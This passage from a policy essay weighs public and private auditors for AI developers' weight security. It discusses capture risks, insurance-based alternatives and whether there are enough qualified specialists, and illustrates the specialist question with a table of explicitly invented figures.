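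The main argument for private oversight is expertise. *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield once directed, points to public regulators' lack of technical knowledge. Private firms could hire specialists faster and change their methods without waiting for a new law. According to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, which summarises a discussion with Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, competition between certifiers could produce a "race to the top" in safety standards.

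Fathom's version differs from Hadfield and Clark's in ways that matter for capture. As Scholl describes it, developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier's only serious sanction would be refusing to certify a developer, which would lose it that client. It could not impose smaller penalties, as a private regulator could under Hadfield and Clark's plan.

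Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price while meeting the government's minimum, as the credit rating agencies did before 2008. He also thinks the obvious remedy, having the government assign verifiers at random, would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient verifier, but verifiers would lose the competition that is supposed to make them improve.

The Gujarat audits suggest a partial answer to that dilemma. Auditors there could not win a client by pleasing it, but they could earn more by being accurate. A government could similarly give more assignments to verifiers whose findings match those of repeat audits. They would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. But this depends on measuring audit quality, so Scholl's objection is stronger for open-ended security work than for pollution readings.

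Hadfield and Freedman, who support a market for verifiers, accept in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that some tasks belong only to government. Their case for a market depends on the licensing authority being willing to remove a bad verifier, even when few others could take over its clients. Governments have hesitated to take that step with large accounting firms.

Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) prefers making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have reason to want a strict audit. This is a better incentive than a verifier's fee, but only for harms that lead to a claim the insurer must pay. If someone stole the example developer's weights and used them in an attack two years later, the victims might never connect the attack with the theft. Some insurers have also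 asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### When public bodies should do the audit

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes to see when governments do the audits themselves. The regimes covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. Public bodies were generally more involved where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, and a few large firms dominated the industry. Private auditors did more where there were many similar things to check, as with radio devices and company accounts.

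Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor that the firm did not choose. It then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the skills and staff to handle the number of audits. Finally, it picks a type of auditor that fits both answers. For AI, they want public bodies directly involved in sensitive tests of a model's internals, and private auditors under public supervision for most governance and security audits.

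They make an exception for security audits that involve access to information whose disclosure would harm the public. The example audit probably falls under that exception, since a thief could use the complete findings to locate the weights and identify which account to steal. In their nuclear case, public bodies judge the cybersecurity audits and help collect the evidence. By the same reasoning, a government should at least appoint the auditor of a leading developer's weight security, even if the auditor works for a private firm. Similarly, in Gujarat's reform, the audited firm neither chose nor paid its private auditors.

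Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but they don't measure whether it works. Their procedure is based on the assumption that an auditor suited to an industry's conditions will be effective. A public auditor also avoids only some of the pressures on a private one. It doesn't need the developer's fee, but its staff may hope to work for the developer later, and the minister responsible for it may want the developer to build a data centre.

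One estimate is that a country with an industry the size of America's would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. It rests on a comparison scaled to the American industry's 2024 value of $25 billion, and the industry has grown considerably since then.

### Are there enough auditors?

The organisations that evaluate AI developers are small but growing. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced roughly $71 million in commitments in August 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform particular jobs, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the system of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

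These figures are more informative about model evaluation than about security. Vals AI's tests would not show who can copy a model's weights, and METR's six people at Anthropic already make up more than 12% of METR's staff. Stein and colleagues think security audits require less specialised knowledge than model testing, so security auditors should be easier to find. An experienced network auditor would still have to learn how developers train and store models.

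The number of people needed depends on what the audit covers. The example audit takes three people 40 days each, or 120 person-days. Ten such audits a year would take 1,200 person-days, about the annual work of six people, which is manageable even now. Examining everything at ten developers, with repeat audits and a body to inspect the auditors, would take far more people than current evaluators employ.

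Strict independence rules shrink the supply by very different amounts. Suppose there are 60 qualified specialists and five developers, and that six specialists left each developer within the past year. These figures are invented:

| Rule | Specialists available to each developer |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 60, shared with the others |
| Nobody audits a developer they left in the past year | 54, shared with the others |
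| Nobody who left any developer in the past year may audit | 30, shared with the others |
| Each specialist works with only one developer at a time | 12 |
| The rules in the last two rows together | 6 |

A cooling-off period that applies only to a specialist's former employer is a small burden. A ban on working with competitors is a much larger one, and developers want it to protect their secrets rather than to make auditors independent. As few as six specialists could form two teams, one to do a narrow audit and one to repeat it, but they couldn't audit the whole company.

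A shortage of qualified auditors therefore does little to justify letting developers choose their auditors or hire them straight after the audit. Audits could instead begin with narrow claims, and organisations could combine their staff, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. For example, a METR researcher who knows how developers store training snapshots could work with a bank's former network auditor, who has never worked for an AI company and may not want to.
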